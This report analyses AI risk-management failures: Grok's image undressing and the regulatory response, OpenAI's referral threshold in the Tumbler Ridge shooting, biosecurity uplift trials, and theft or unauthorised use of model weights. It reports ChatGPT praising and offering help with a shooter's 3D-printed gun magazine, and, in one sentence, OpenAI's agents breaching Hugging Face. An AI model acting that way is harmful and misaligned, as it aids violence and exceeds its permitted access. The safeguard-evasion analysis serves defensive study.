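Ofcom, the British media regulator, is examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, which the public documents do not show. It opened its investigation in January 2026 and announced in October that it had used its formal powers to gather extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with its duties. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X may respond before a final decision. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

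The company, now named SpaceXSI, has meanwhile tightened its rules. Its acceptable use policy, effective from 14 August 2026, expressly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" (SpaceXSI, 2026). In Britain it has also stopped users of the standalone Grok service from generating, viewing or sharing pornographic content, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. The same article reports that Reuters had earlier found Grok still sexualising pictures of people after users said explicitly that the subjects had not consented.

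Other governments acted faster, but their actions had less lasting effect. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Indonesia blocked access to Grok and that India ordered X to review the chatbot's technology and governance and to punish offending users. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that some national bans ended after the company added safety measures.

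The European Union changed its AI law because of the case. Since 2 December 2026, the law has banned tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. A day after the ban took effect, Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed another rule or should enforce those it had. The Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to deal with systemic risks, and Vergnolle treats the Commission's investigation under it as a test the regulators have yet to pass.

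### How a list leaves risks out

Staff who work from a fixed list of risks ask specific questions, such as whether the model helps someone make a pathogen, instead of asking what could go wrong with the product. They write tests for those questions and report the results, but even good tests can't show that the list is missing a risk. Three months after the Grok episode, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still organised its assessment of safety-relevant behaviour around malicious use and loss of control.

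Companies that take their risk categories from the same source also share its omissions. xAI took its December definition of catastrophe from Californian law and its four later categories from the EU code, which most of its competitors have also signed. METR found many common elements in the policies of twelve companies. This agreement would be some evidence that the list is complete if the companies had worked independently, but the more they copied, the less evidence it provides.

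The risks an analyst finds also depend on the method used to search for them. Two methods of hazard analysis, for example, would treat Grok's edit button quite differently. In a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineer goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could break. But Grok can undress someone in a photo without any part breaking, because the image model edits the photo as asked and the account posts the result as designed. In a system-theoretic process analysis, the engineer lists the actions by which people and software control the system and asks when each would be dangerous. Publishing an edited photo is one such action, and it is dangerous when the person in the photo has not agreed. The part-by-part method is better at finding failures such as a filter that crashes under heavy traffic and lets everything through.

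Comparisons of larger lists support the same conclusion, though less directly. In early 2025 the MIT AI Risk Repository held 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, or about 22 from each. Many entries overlap in meaning, so these figures don't show that a typical framework covers only 2% of the field. But the repository has since grown to more than 1,600 entries, and unless all the new ones are rewordings, the first 43 frameworks missed some risks.

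The risks on a list may differ from those that materialise. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) extracted 2,863 distinct risks from some 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They compared these risks with the MIT repository and with 869 incidents in a database built from news reports. Developers wrote mostly about technical risks such as bias and model limitations, which account for over half the harms in the incidents. Researchers favoured governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for less than 15%. Both groups paid too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which were involved in the largest share of incidents.

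Rao and colleagues suspect that people neglect misuse because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. That explanation doesn't fit Grok well, because many people were already making such pictures elsewhere. The comparison itself also calls for caution, because a language model did most of the sorting and agreed with human labels in 84% of a sample, news outlets favour striking harms, and most developers on Hugging Face are not frontier companies.

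Lists of remedies have gaps too. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) started from a taxonomy of safeguards that other researchers had compiled from published frameworks. It then used a language model to extract from 6,893 news articles what organisations had done about AI failures. Of 23,994 labels, 9,629 (40%) fell outside the original taxonomy. The new categories include legal enforcement and restrictions on a system or feature, such as X's paywall. The study did not directly measure missing risks, but it shows how much a list drawn from the literature can omit about practice.

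*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) examines how companies choose which risks to manage. The preprint, which Maynard rewrote from a draft by an Anthropic model, compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. It identifies four filters that determine whether a risk stays in a company's framework: whether the company can measure it, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much managing it would disadvantage the company against competitors. The comparison doesn't include xAI, but the filters are useful for its case. A tester could have measured Grok's willingness to undress people in an afternoon, and an auditor could have repeated the test. The filters that could have excluded this risk are therefore severity, because the framework's threshold was far too high to cover such images, and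 possibly the competitive disadvantage of restricting a feature that coincided with record engagement.

### Estimating what two teams have missed

A company can't count the risks it has overlooked, but it can estimate their number with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use for animal populations. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch is marked.

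Suppose one team finds 20 risks, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's 20. If it has also found half of all the risks there are, its 15 are half the total, so about 30 exist:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Between them the teams have found 25 (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves about 5 that neither has seen.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 12 would give a total of 25 and about 2 unseen risks, while an overlap of 8 would give 37 or 38 and about 10 unseen. Someone also has to decide when two entries describe the same risk. If one team writes "malicious use" and the other writes "users undress strangers", a lenient judge will count them as a match, and each such match lowers the estimate.

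The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. Both assumptions fail when the teams think alike. If there are 40 risks, for example, two teams with the same training might be able to notice only 25 of them. One team finds 20 of those 25 and the other finds 15. If they search independently within the 25, they will have about 12 in common (20 × 15 ÷ 25), and the formula will give a total of 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so they conclude that 2 are left, when there are actually 17.

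In the extreme case, the second team works from the first team's list. All 15 of its risks are then among the first team's 20, so the formula gives a total of 20 and nothing appears to be missing. Two companies that take their categories from the same code would get much the same result by comparing lists. A better second team would start somewhere else, for example by asking what a spiteful user would do with each new feature. If the teams specialise in different kinds of risk, the overlap may be too small and the estimate too high, but that error at least prompts people to look again.

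### The case for a short list

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, explaining, according to Maynard, that it wanted the framework to prevent harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. There is a good argument for this narrower focus, since expert time is scarce, a pandemic is worse than almost anything else on a long list, and a team that must report on two hundred risks may examine none of them properly.

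Long forms do encourage box-ticking. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model cards with a risk section, but 52,983 of them kept the default template, a placeholder for the developer to replace with details of the risks. Adding a heading on sexual images to xAI's framework would have achieved nothing if the text beneath it had been only a sentence about taking safety seriously.

The argument for concentrating on catastrophe works only if somebody deals properly with the other risks elsewhere. OpenAI moved persuasion to its usage policies and misuse investigations, where, as Maynard points out, it had no published thresholds and no responses fixed in advance. xAI's ban on sexualising people lacked both too. In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation" in a document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Maynard finds little evidence that the danger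 had suddenly grown in between.

Dealing with such a risk need not take much effort away from work on pandemics. If Grok complied with half of all requests to undress someone, a tester who made ten such requests before the launch would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing it comply at least once. A stricter company might have made a thousand attempts and released the feature only if none succeeded. Even then, the true compliance rate could have been as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Grok posted roughly 200,000 sexualised images of women a day in early January. With that many requests a day, up to 600 would still have succeeded, so the company would also have needed someone watching for them.

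## Misjudged likelihood and severity in the Tumbler Ridge and biological misuse cases

Before launching Grok's edit button, xAI could have made ten requests to see how Grok would behave. OpenAI's staff had no such test in June 2025, when they had to judge whether a ChatGPT user who wrote about shooting people would do it. They banned the account and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

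OpenAI had identified the risk, so the question is how well it estimated the danger. Companies face a similar task when they estimate how much AI helps people make biological weapons, but they have no past cases to learn from.

### What OpenAI saw and decided

An automated system at OpenAI flagged the account. Staff then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described this process in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack. She wrote that OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

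OpenAI's first public statement described the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Someone can be dangerous without a plan, so a reviewer who looks for planning will refer fewer people than one who looks for risk. The difference between the two wordings may only reflect loose drafting.

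Little of what Van Rootselaar wrote before the ban is public. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that she had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* cites later reporting that the ban followed a discussion of an attack on a famous real shopping mall. If so, she had named a target, which makes a threat more credible but not more imminent.

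Victims' relatives, students and teachers suing OpenAI allege that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, but his quoted denial does not address whether a safety team recommended a referral. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province similarly alleges in its own lawsuit that the reviewers considered the user a credible risk.

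If the allegation is true, the reviewers judged the danger about right and their superiors overruled them, much as OpenAI overruled its testers before the GPT-4o update. If the allegation is false, the reviewers either underestimated the danger or applied a rule that excluded it.

### Why imminence was the wrong question

The attack came nearly eight months after the ban. Even a reviewer who knew in June that it would happen the following February could have correctly concluded that it was not imminent. The threshold could therefore fail even if nobody misjudged how likely the user was to become violent. Requiring imminence is sensible for an emergency call, when police may have to act within hours, but it is a poor way to decide whether somebody should look into a person who may be dangerous over the next year.

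OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for users who may be dangerous even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June.

She also wrote that the company had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so that work began before the shooting. If OpenAI had already adopted looser criteria by then, it could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old ones, and might have found the shooter's. Her letter doesn't mention doing so. In September the AI minister's office said that OpenAI had undertaken a review of past cases, according to Narcity. A company that changes a threshold should review its old decisions at once, because they are the easiest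 place to look for people the previous rule missed.

OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated system. The minister's office said it was too early to call the measures sufficient, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing the company's practices. Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

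### What a lower threshold costs

OpenAI defended a high threshold for reporting users to police by arguing that unannounced visits can distress the user and that reporting raises privacy concerns. The argument has merit because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it.

Suppose a company's system flags 10,000 accounts in a year, and five of the users later commit serious violence. (These numbers are invented.) Reviewers rank the accounts by how dangerous they look, and the company decides how far down the list to act.

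| Accounts referred to police | Users who later become violent | Users who don't | Extra referrals for each extra violent user found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 300 | 3 | 297 | 140 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 1,996 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 9,995 | 8,000 |

Even very good reviewers would mostly report people who would never have hurt anyone. If they recognised four of the five violent users and wrongly reported only 5% of everyone else, 500 of their 504 reports would be mistaken.

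Each false report gives the police somebody's name and private conversations. Some of these people will be writing a novel or testing how a chatbot responds to shocking statements. Others will be frightened by their own thoughts, and may stop telling anyone about them once they know the company might call the police.

These drawbacks justify having a threshold, but the company still has to decide where to set it. To do so, it must estimate how often reporting a future attacker prevents the attack, and judge how many false reports are acceptable for each attack prevented. Suppose police prevent half of the attacks they hear about in advance, and society would accept up to 1,000 reports to prevent one attack. The company should then report everyone in any group where at least one person in 500 would become violent. In the table, the first 300 accounts meet this threshold and the next 1,700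 do not.

At that break-even point, the company would report someone who is 99.8% likely never to attack anyone. Few people would describe such a person as a credible and imminent risk. The break-even probability is so low because a mass shooting is so severe. OpenAI's wording made serious harm a condition for a referral, but it didn't lower the required probability as the possible harm increased.

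The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If police could prevent only one attack in 20, the company would need at least one violent user in 50, and only the first 20 accounts would qualify. Police who received thousands of reports might also examine each one less carefully, making every report less useful. O'Leary's letter gives no count of flagged or referred accounts, so an outsider cannot tell from it which row of the table applied to OpenAI.

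According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the EU and the United States already allowed, but didn't require, the company to share personal data with authorities to protect the public in June 2025. Steps short of a police report were also available, such as asking a specialist for a second opinion or watching closely for a new account.

### The second account

Van Rootselaar did use another account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who come back, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

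Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that the shooter asked ChatGPT how to test a gun magazine in September 2025. A week later, she showed it a photo of one she had made with a 3D printer, and ChatGPT called it "super cute". About six weeks after that, it offered to help with a fault in the device.

These conversations are shocking, but they happened after the June decision, so they count against the later monitoring rather than the decision itself. By September the user had gone from describing violence to making gun parts, which is much stronger evidence of danger, and OpenAI did not connect her with the person it had banned. Banning users and watching for their return is a reasonable design, but the watching failed in this case. A ban also cuts the company off from the one account it knows to be worrying, so OpenAI should have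 expected any later warning signs to appear elsewhere.

### What hindsight can establish

Reviewers can miss an attacker without making a mistake. In the invented example, a company that refers 20 accounts should expect to miss four of the five violent users even if everyone applies the rule perfectly. The attack is a reason to ask whether the rule was right, but it can't show whether this account looked worse in June than hundreds of others.

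OpenAI could test that with its own records. It could mix the account's June conversations with those of other users flagged at about the same time, remove anything that identifies the shooter, and ask experienced threat assessors who don't know the case to rank the users by apparent risk. If most assessors ranked her near the top, the reviewers or their superiors missed something visible. If they ranked her in the middle, even a much lower threshold might not have caught her.

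No one can know whether a report to police would have prevented the attack. Castanet reports that police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. Learning about the conversations about shooting people might have led officers to act differently, or they might have filed the report and done nothing more.

Some of the missing evidence may soon become public. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that OpenAI failed to keep the chat records sealed. The logs should help establish what the reviewers could have read. Their recommendations will be in internal messages, which the lawsuits may make public. British Columbia's suit is less certain to continue because the government that filed it lost an election. In November the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the incoming premier to confirm that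 he would continue it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

### Forecasting an epidemic that has not happened

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers were judging a real user, and what she went on to do became public. But no one is known to have caused an epidemic with the help of AI, so a company estimating that risk has no outcomes to check its estimate against. It relies on expert opinion and on tests of separate steps.

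The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* was the largest survey of expert opinion when it appeared in 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, as measured by the Virology Capabilities Test.

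Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had risen fivefold while they still thought the rise was years away. But such an early pass could also mean that the test is less closely tied to real danger than they had assumed. After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. This suggests that forecasters did not simply raise their estimates fivefold, though the comparison is rough because the group was different and the question also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

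The median also doesn't show how widely the experts disagreed. A quarter of the 77 gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. A company could defend either a very relaxed policy or a very strict one by choosing which experts to rely on.

Waiting would not show which figure is right either. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Someone who started out undecided between the two figures would learn almost nothing from a decade without one.

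### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can measure whether AI helps an untrained person do laboratory work, which is one step toward making a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, with almost no instructions, on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that is not known to cause disease.

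Of the 77 people with AI, four completed all three core tasks (5.2%). Of the 76 without it, five did (6.6%). Parry and colleagues had collected predictions before the results came out:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

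Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. They came closest, but they too expected AI to help more than it did.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing how few people had finished, they added an analysis that combined the evidence from all the tasks. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

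Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell task, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial may understate what AI could do for a determined attacker. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Real attackers could practise for longer and would now have better models. But they would also have to find a laboratory and buy materials, both of which the researchers provided, and link tasks that the researchers had separated and partly simplified.

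AI helps novices far more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written biology problems, with access to several models over longer periods. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The two studies are compatible if beginners struggle mainly with laboratory work, where a text answer can't replace practice. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

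Forecasters expected AI to pass a difficult virology test later than it did, and they overestimated how much AI would help a beginner. These errors push a risk estimate in opposite directions and might partly cancel out, but a company can't count on that. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

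### Safeguards before proof

Companies had to act before this trial had a result. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with biological and similar weapons, and in July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. Both companies called these measures precautionary. Anthropic had not established that its model crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out.

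The main reason for acting early is that testing can take too long. One of the laboratory trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that a team of four spent more than a year on it, whereas a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still at work. Companies had previously ruled out danger on the grounds that models did worse than experts on biology tests. Once models did better, the tests could no longer be used this way, and nothing equally quick had replaced them.

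Safeguards also take months to develop. A company that waits for a trial to prove they are needed may have to release the model without adequate protection or delay it while engineers build them. If it starts early, it can find out how often its filters block legitimate scientists and fix the filters before the risk grows.

Safeguards could prevent many deaths even if an epidemic is unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the difference is 850 expected deaths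 a year. AI companies can't credit their filters with the whole reduction, because the lower estimate also assumes screening by DNA sellers.

The trial suggests that models from mid-2025 gave most novices little help, so the safeguards may have stopped few or no attacks. Installing them was still reasonable, because the companies did not yet have this result, and even the trial does not rule out that the models more than doubled a novice's chance of success on a typical task. If it is unfair to condemn the Tumbler Ridge reviewers purely by the outcome, it is also unfair to judge the precaution that way.

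In the summer of 2025, OpenAI applied nearly opposite standards of proof to the two risks. It strengthened its biological safeguards without definite evidence of danger, but would refer a user to the police only if the danger was credible and imminent. Some difference makes sense, because a scientist blocked by a filter can usually look elsewhere, while a police visit can do lasting harm to a family. An epidemic could also kill far more people than a shooting. These reasons support a higher threshold for calling the police, but not one so high that it excludes almost any attack that isn't about to happen.

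A precaution is also easier to justify when the company can change it later. A company can loosen or tighten the filters on a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published model weights if a later trial finds a large effect. A company that acts early still has to estimate the risk, because knowing only that it cannot rule the risk out does not help it decide how strong the safeguards need to be.

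### Availability bias

Schuett's list of causes includes availability bias, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This works well enough when people remember events in proportion to how often they occur, but it misleads them when they remember an event because it was recent or dramatic, or because they were there.

The bias could have led people to underestimate or overestimate the risk in either case. A reviewer who has read thousands of violent fantasies that apparently led to nothing may think of those when the next one arrives, and underestimate it. After Tumbler Ridge, the same reviewer may think of the shooting every time and refer too many people. Biological misuse could seem unlikely to someone because they can't recall an epidemic caused with AI, or likely because they can easily recall a pandemic.

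There is little evidence that the bias played a part. The best hint is that the virologists predicted 30% of novices without AI would complete the core tasks, when fewer than 7% did. Virologists work with people who have learned to do these tasks, and may find it hard to picture someone who can't. But they may also have misunderstood how little instruction the participants would get. Only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between their predictions and everyone else's were not statistically significant.

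There isn't even weak evidence that bias affected OpenAI's decision, because the company has not described how individual reviewers reasoned. The threshold is enough to explain the outcome, since an unbiased reviewer who found no sign of an imminent attack would also have closed the file.

OpenAI could test for the bias by having one group of reviewers assess a set of old cases in an ordinary week and a second group assess the same cases just after a widely reported attack. If the second group referred many more accounts under the same written criteria, the news had influenced them. Comparing referrals before and after February 2026 would not work, because OpenAI changed its criteria over roughly the same period.

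## Theft of models and safeguards that an intruder can go around

Jesse Van Rootselaar got around OpenAI's ban by using a second account. Schuett's example of someone deliberately getting around a safeguard was the theft of an unreleased model. Nobody is publicly known to have broken into a leading AI company and stolen such a model yet, but people have leaked one company's weights, read another's internal discussions, copied a third's trade secrets and used a fourth's restricted model without permission.

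Theft of a model's weights would be the worst kind of intrusion because it removes many safeguards at once. A company's filters, account bans and monitoring run on its own computers, but a thief would run the model somewhere else. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent for having such a model process about 750 words. A thief would pay only the processing cost. The company couldn't get the model back, because the thief could make as many copies as they liked.

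### An intruder chooses the weak point

Suppose a company has ten routes to its model weights, such as an employee's account, a supplier or a forgotten copy, and guards nine of them perfectly. If faults occur at random across the routes, the safeguards stop 90% of them. But an intruder who knows which route is open will use it, so the safeguards will almost never stop that intruder.

An intruder who doesn't know can try the routes one after another. The result then depends on how often the company notices a failed attempt and shuts the intruder out for good:

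| Threat | Chance that the company stops it |
| --- | --- |
| Random fault | 90% |
| Intruder who picks a route blindly and tries once | 90% |
| Intruder who tries every route, when the company notices half of failed attempts | 80% |
| The same intruder, when the company notices one failed attempt in ten | 35% |
| Intruder who knows the open route | 0% |

Guarding nine of ten routes to a model stops 90% of thieves only if they choose a route at random and give up after one try. A manager who reads that 90% of routes are guarded may expect too much protection. Stronger guards on the nine closed routes would not raise the share of thieves stopped. Detecting more failed attempts would help against intruders who have to search for the open route, even if it stayed open.

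RAND catalogued 38 kinds of attack on model weights in nine categories, and warns that spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says that defenders in cybersecurity generally have to cover every route because an attacker needs only one success. The intruder can also be an AI model, as when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026.

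Past frequency is a poor guide to the risk of theft because burglaries, unlike floods, become more common when a data centre holds something more valuable. An intruder who finds a route that nobody has used in ten years can then use it every week.

A company also counts only the intrusions it detects. According to RAND, most groups that carry out sustained, targeted attacks stay active for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced states' attacks that they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on detected attacks would be too low, especially for the most capable attackers.

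### What people took and what they did not

The known cases differ a great deal in what the company lost:

| Case | What left the company's control | What apparently stayed inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | The complete model weights | Meta's internal systems |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details of AI designs, from staff discussions | Model weights, customer data |
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | More than 2,000 pages on chips, data centres and software | Model weights |
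| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model | Model weights |
| Copying of Claude, reported in 2026 | More than 16 million exchanges with the model | Model weights |

Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. RAND calls this an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and says a leak from the French company Mistral was arguably another. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access.

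Meta decided case by case who could have LLaMA, but it sent approved recipients the complete weights, so any of them could leak the model. The leak is good evidence that this safeguard was weak, but it probably did limited harm, since Meta released the next version openly a few months later.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data, and they believed he or she was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024.

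Knowing who the hacker was doesn't help much in judging OpenAI's security, because a foreign intelligence agency could have used any opening that a lone hacker found. It may help in guessing what happened to the stolen details. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident before Aschenbrenner joined.

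### The engineer who already had access

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres, so he did not need to break in to copy it. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he copied more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's chips, a network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department's list of what he took does not include model weights.

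During the same period, Ding was founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He still worked at Google in December 2023, a year and a half after he had started copying. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* relays a report that he arranged to appear to be at the office while he was pitching the company in China. Records of who is in the building are weak evidence when an employee wants to mislead the people reading them.

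A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had argued that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, as Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge let the trade-secret convictions stand and on 1 September sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison.

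Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His purpose matters a great deal for the espionage charges and for estimating the damage, but less for judging Google's safeguards, because an employee with another buyer in mind could have copied the same files.

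### A restricted model and an uninvited group

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would let only a limited number of companies test Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed source. They reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Fortune (2026) wrote about them two days after Bloomberg did.

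Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, The Next Web reports.

Unauthorised use is much less serious than theft if the company notices it, because the model still runs on computers that the company or its partners control. They can cut off the intruders and may be able to read their prompts. Anthropic's statement did not make clear whether the company had noticed this group before reporters asked.

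Anthropic's main safeguard for Mythos was a list of companies it trusted. Even a short list can give many people access, since each company has employees and contractors, and vendors may have access too. Meta and Mistral had already had much the same problem. Mythos was better protected in one respect, because Anthropic kept the weights to itself, so the group could not post the model publicly.

### Copying a model through its answers

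A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Researchers call this distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude in breach of its rules. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

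That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy paying customer could also reach. A limit on each account strict enough to stop the copying would therefore inconvenience many legitimate users. Anthropic sells answers to questions, so it can't close this route the way it could delete a forgotten copy of the weights. It has to look for patterns across many accounts and accept some mistakes.

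These figures come from Anthropic and concern its competitors. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much ability the copies gained. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 agreed that nobody knew how feasible such attacks on AI models were. Anthropic's main safety argument, that copied models may lack the original's safeguards, is plausible because the copier decides which answers to train on. But a partial copy is less dangerous than the stolen original, and counting both in one total for "model theft" would hide that difference.

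### Weights are large and ideas are small

The size of model weights helps the defender. RAND estimates that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and transferring two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. A company that limits how fast data can leave the computers holding the weights therefore has more time to notice a theft. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits incredibly useful, but others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt ordinary use.

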